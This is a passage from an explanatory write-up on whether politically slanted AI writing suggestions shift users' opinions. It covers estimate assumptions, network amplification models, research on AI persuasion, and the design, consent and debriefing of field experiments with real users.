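| Only 3% of people write about the issue with the tool | 0.0006 |

The second row is quite likely to apply, because even the deliberately slanted assistants in the 2023 experiment often gave suggestions that didn't support the intended side. The last row is also quite likely to apply, at least for an issue like fracking, which most people never write about.

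The calculation also assumes that every user sees suggestions with the same lean, that ordinary users respond like the participants in the experiments, that effects don't build up over repeated sessions, and that people don't influence each other. Because the estimate is an average, it misses shifts in opposite directions that cancel out.

### Scale and repetition

One reason for concern is that many people use the same few models. Chance differences between writers cancel out over millions of people, but a lean shared by the models would remain, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies lean in largely similar directions. Repeated use could also enlarge the shift. If the lasting part of the shift from each session simply added up, ten sessions would raise the estimate from 0.006 points to 0.06.

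People also read what others have written with AI. In a persuasion experiment by Röttger and colleagues, paragraphs written with AI moved readers' agreement 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale than human paragraphs did. Jakesch and colleagues add that text written with a slanted model can end up in the training data of later models, which may make those models even more slanted.

Tsirtsis and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how small biases could spread. Each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original view and the opinions they read from their contacts. An AI tool edits those opinions first, moving each one part of the way towards a fixed point. In the simplest version, where everyone's posts pass through the tool and all people are equally stubborn, the final shift in average opinion is the bias of a single round of edits multiplied by

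(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Here λ is the weight people give to their original view, and 1 − m is how far the tool moves an opinion towards its fixed point. The formula also assumes that influence between people is evenly balanced, as between friends who affect each other equally. Suppose the tool moves opinions a tenth of the way, so m = 0.9. If λ is 0.1, the multiplier is 0.9 / 0.19 = 4.7. If λ is 0.3, it falls to 1.9, and if λ is 0.5, it is 0.9, which means no amplification.

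In simulations on real social networks, with edits estimated from Gemma 3, the shift was up to 8.9 times the initial bias. That figure depends heavily on how readily people adopt the opinions they read, which the researchers varied in the simulation but did not measure. The model also leaves out competing sources of news and argument, which anyone using it to predict real opinion would have to add.

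Nobody has shown that the inline suggestions in everyday tools favor one side of the issues people write about, or that seeing such suggestions without using them changes anyone's mind. Much of any shift may fade, and products that favor different sides may partly offset one another. For now, caution about applying the results to unused suggestions in everyday tools seems better supported. The concern about opinion shifts is more convincing for complete drafts and rewrites, because people often adopt those as their own and other people then read them.

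### Experiments with real users

A company could answer much of this question by randomly turning suggestions off for some users and later comparing the two groups' opinions. That comparison would combine the effect of seeing suggestions with the effect of accepting them. To measure the effect of seeing alone, the company would have to show some users suggestions they couldn't insert, and few people would put up with that in their daily work. A short trial with paid volunteers, in their own email program, is more realistic.

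Such a study would have to be very large. With the inputs above, people who write about an issue would shift by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 points immediately and by 0.02 points in the longer run. Detecting a shift of 0.08 points takes about 3,500 people per group, and detecting 0.02 takes about 57,000. If only one user in ten writes about the issue and researchers survey all users, the average effect falls to a tenth and the required sample grows a hundredfold. Surveying only people who had written about the issue before the experiment started would be more efficient. Choosing people by what they write during the experiment would bias the result, because suggestions can influence which topics people write about.

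Researchers could also vary the slant without showing anyone more of it than the ordinary tool does. The program could generate several suggestions and show the most balanced one to a random half of users, while the other half kept the usual version. Röttger and colleagues used a similar method to choose AI paragraphs closer to each writer's own position. It reduced the exaggeration of writers' views by 55%, whereas an instruction to preserve the writer's position had no significant effect. But writers preferred the AI paragraph only 49% of the time, compared with 59% without the method. If users also like more balanced autocomplete suggestions less, they may stop reading them, and a smaller opinion shift could come from inattention rather than from the reduced slant.

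A study that adds slant needs stricter limits. Researchers might keep each side's share of the suggestions between 40% and 60%, avoid medical decisions and upcoming elections, and agree in advance on when to stop the study. These limits make the effect harder to detect, which is a reason to prefer designs that remove slant.

A separate organisation should run the opinion survey. The company would then need to share only a random code for each person's group, not their text. If colleagues read each other's messages, people in the control group may pick up opinions from people who saw the suggestions. Giving everyone in an office the same version of the tool would reduce this, but researchers would then need even more people.

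Accepting a product's terms of service is not meaningful consent to an experiment on political opinions. Researchers could instead recruit volunteers, tell them that the study includes opinion surveys and may change features of their writing tool, and explain its exact purpose at the end. The people who receive the volunteers' emails will not have consented, which is another reason to keep any slant added to the suggestions small.

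Researchers can't rely on a debriefing to reverse the shift, since the one Dolan describes did not reliably reduce it. The late debriefing by Jakesch and colleagues also linked to a nonpartisan overview of the arguments for and against social media. People finished it in a median of 109 seconds, and many left comments, which the researchers describe as exceptionally positive. Supplying the arguments that the suggestions left out might work better than telling people that the tool was biased. Researchers could test this by asking the opinion question again after each kind of debriefing.
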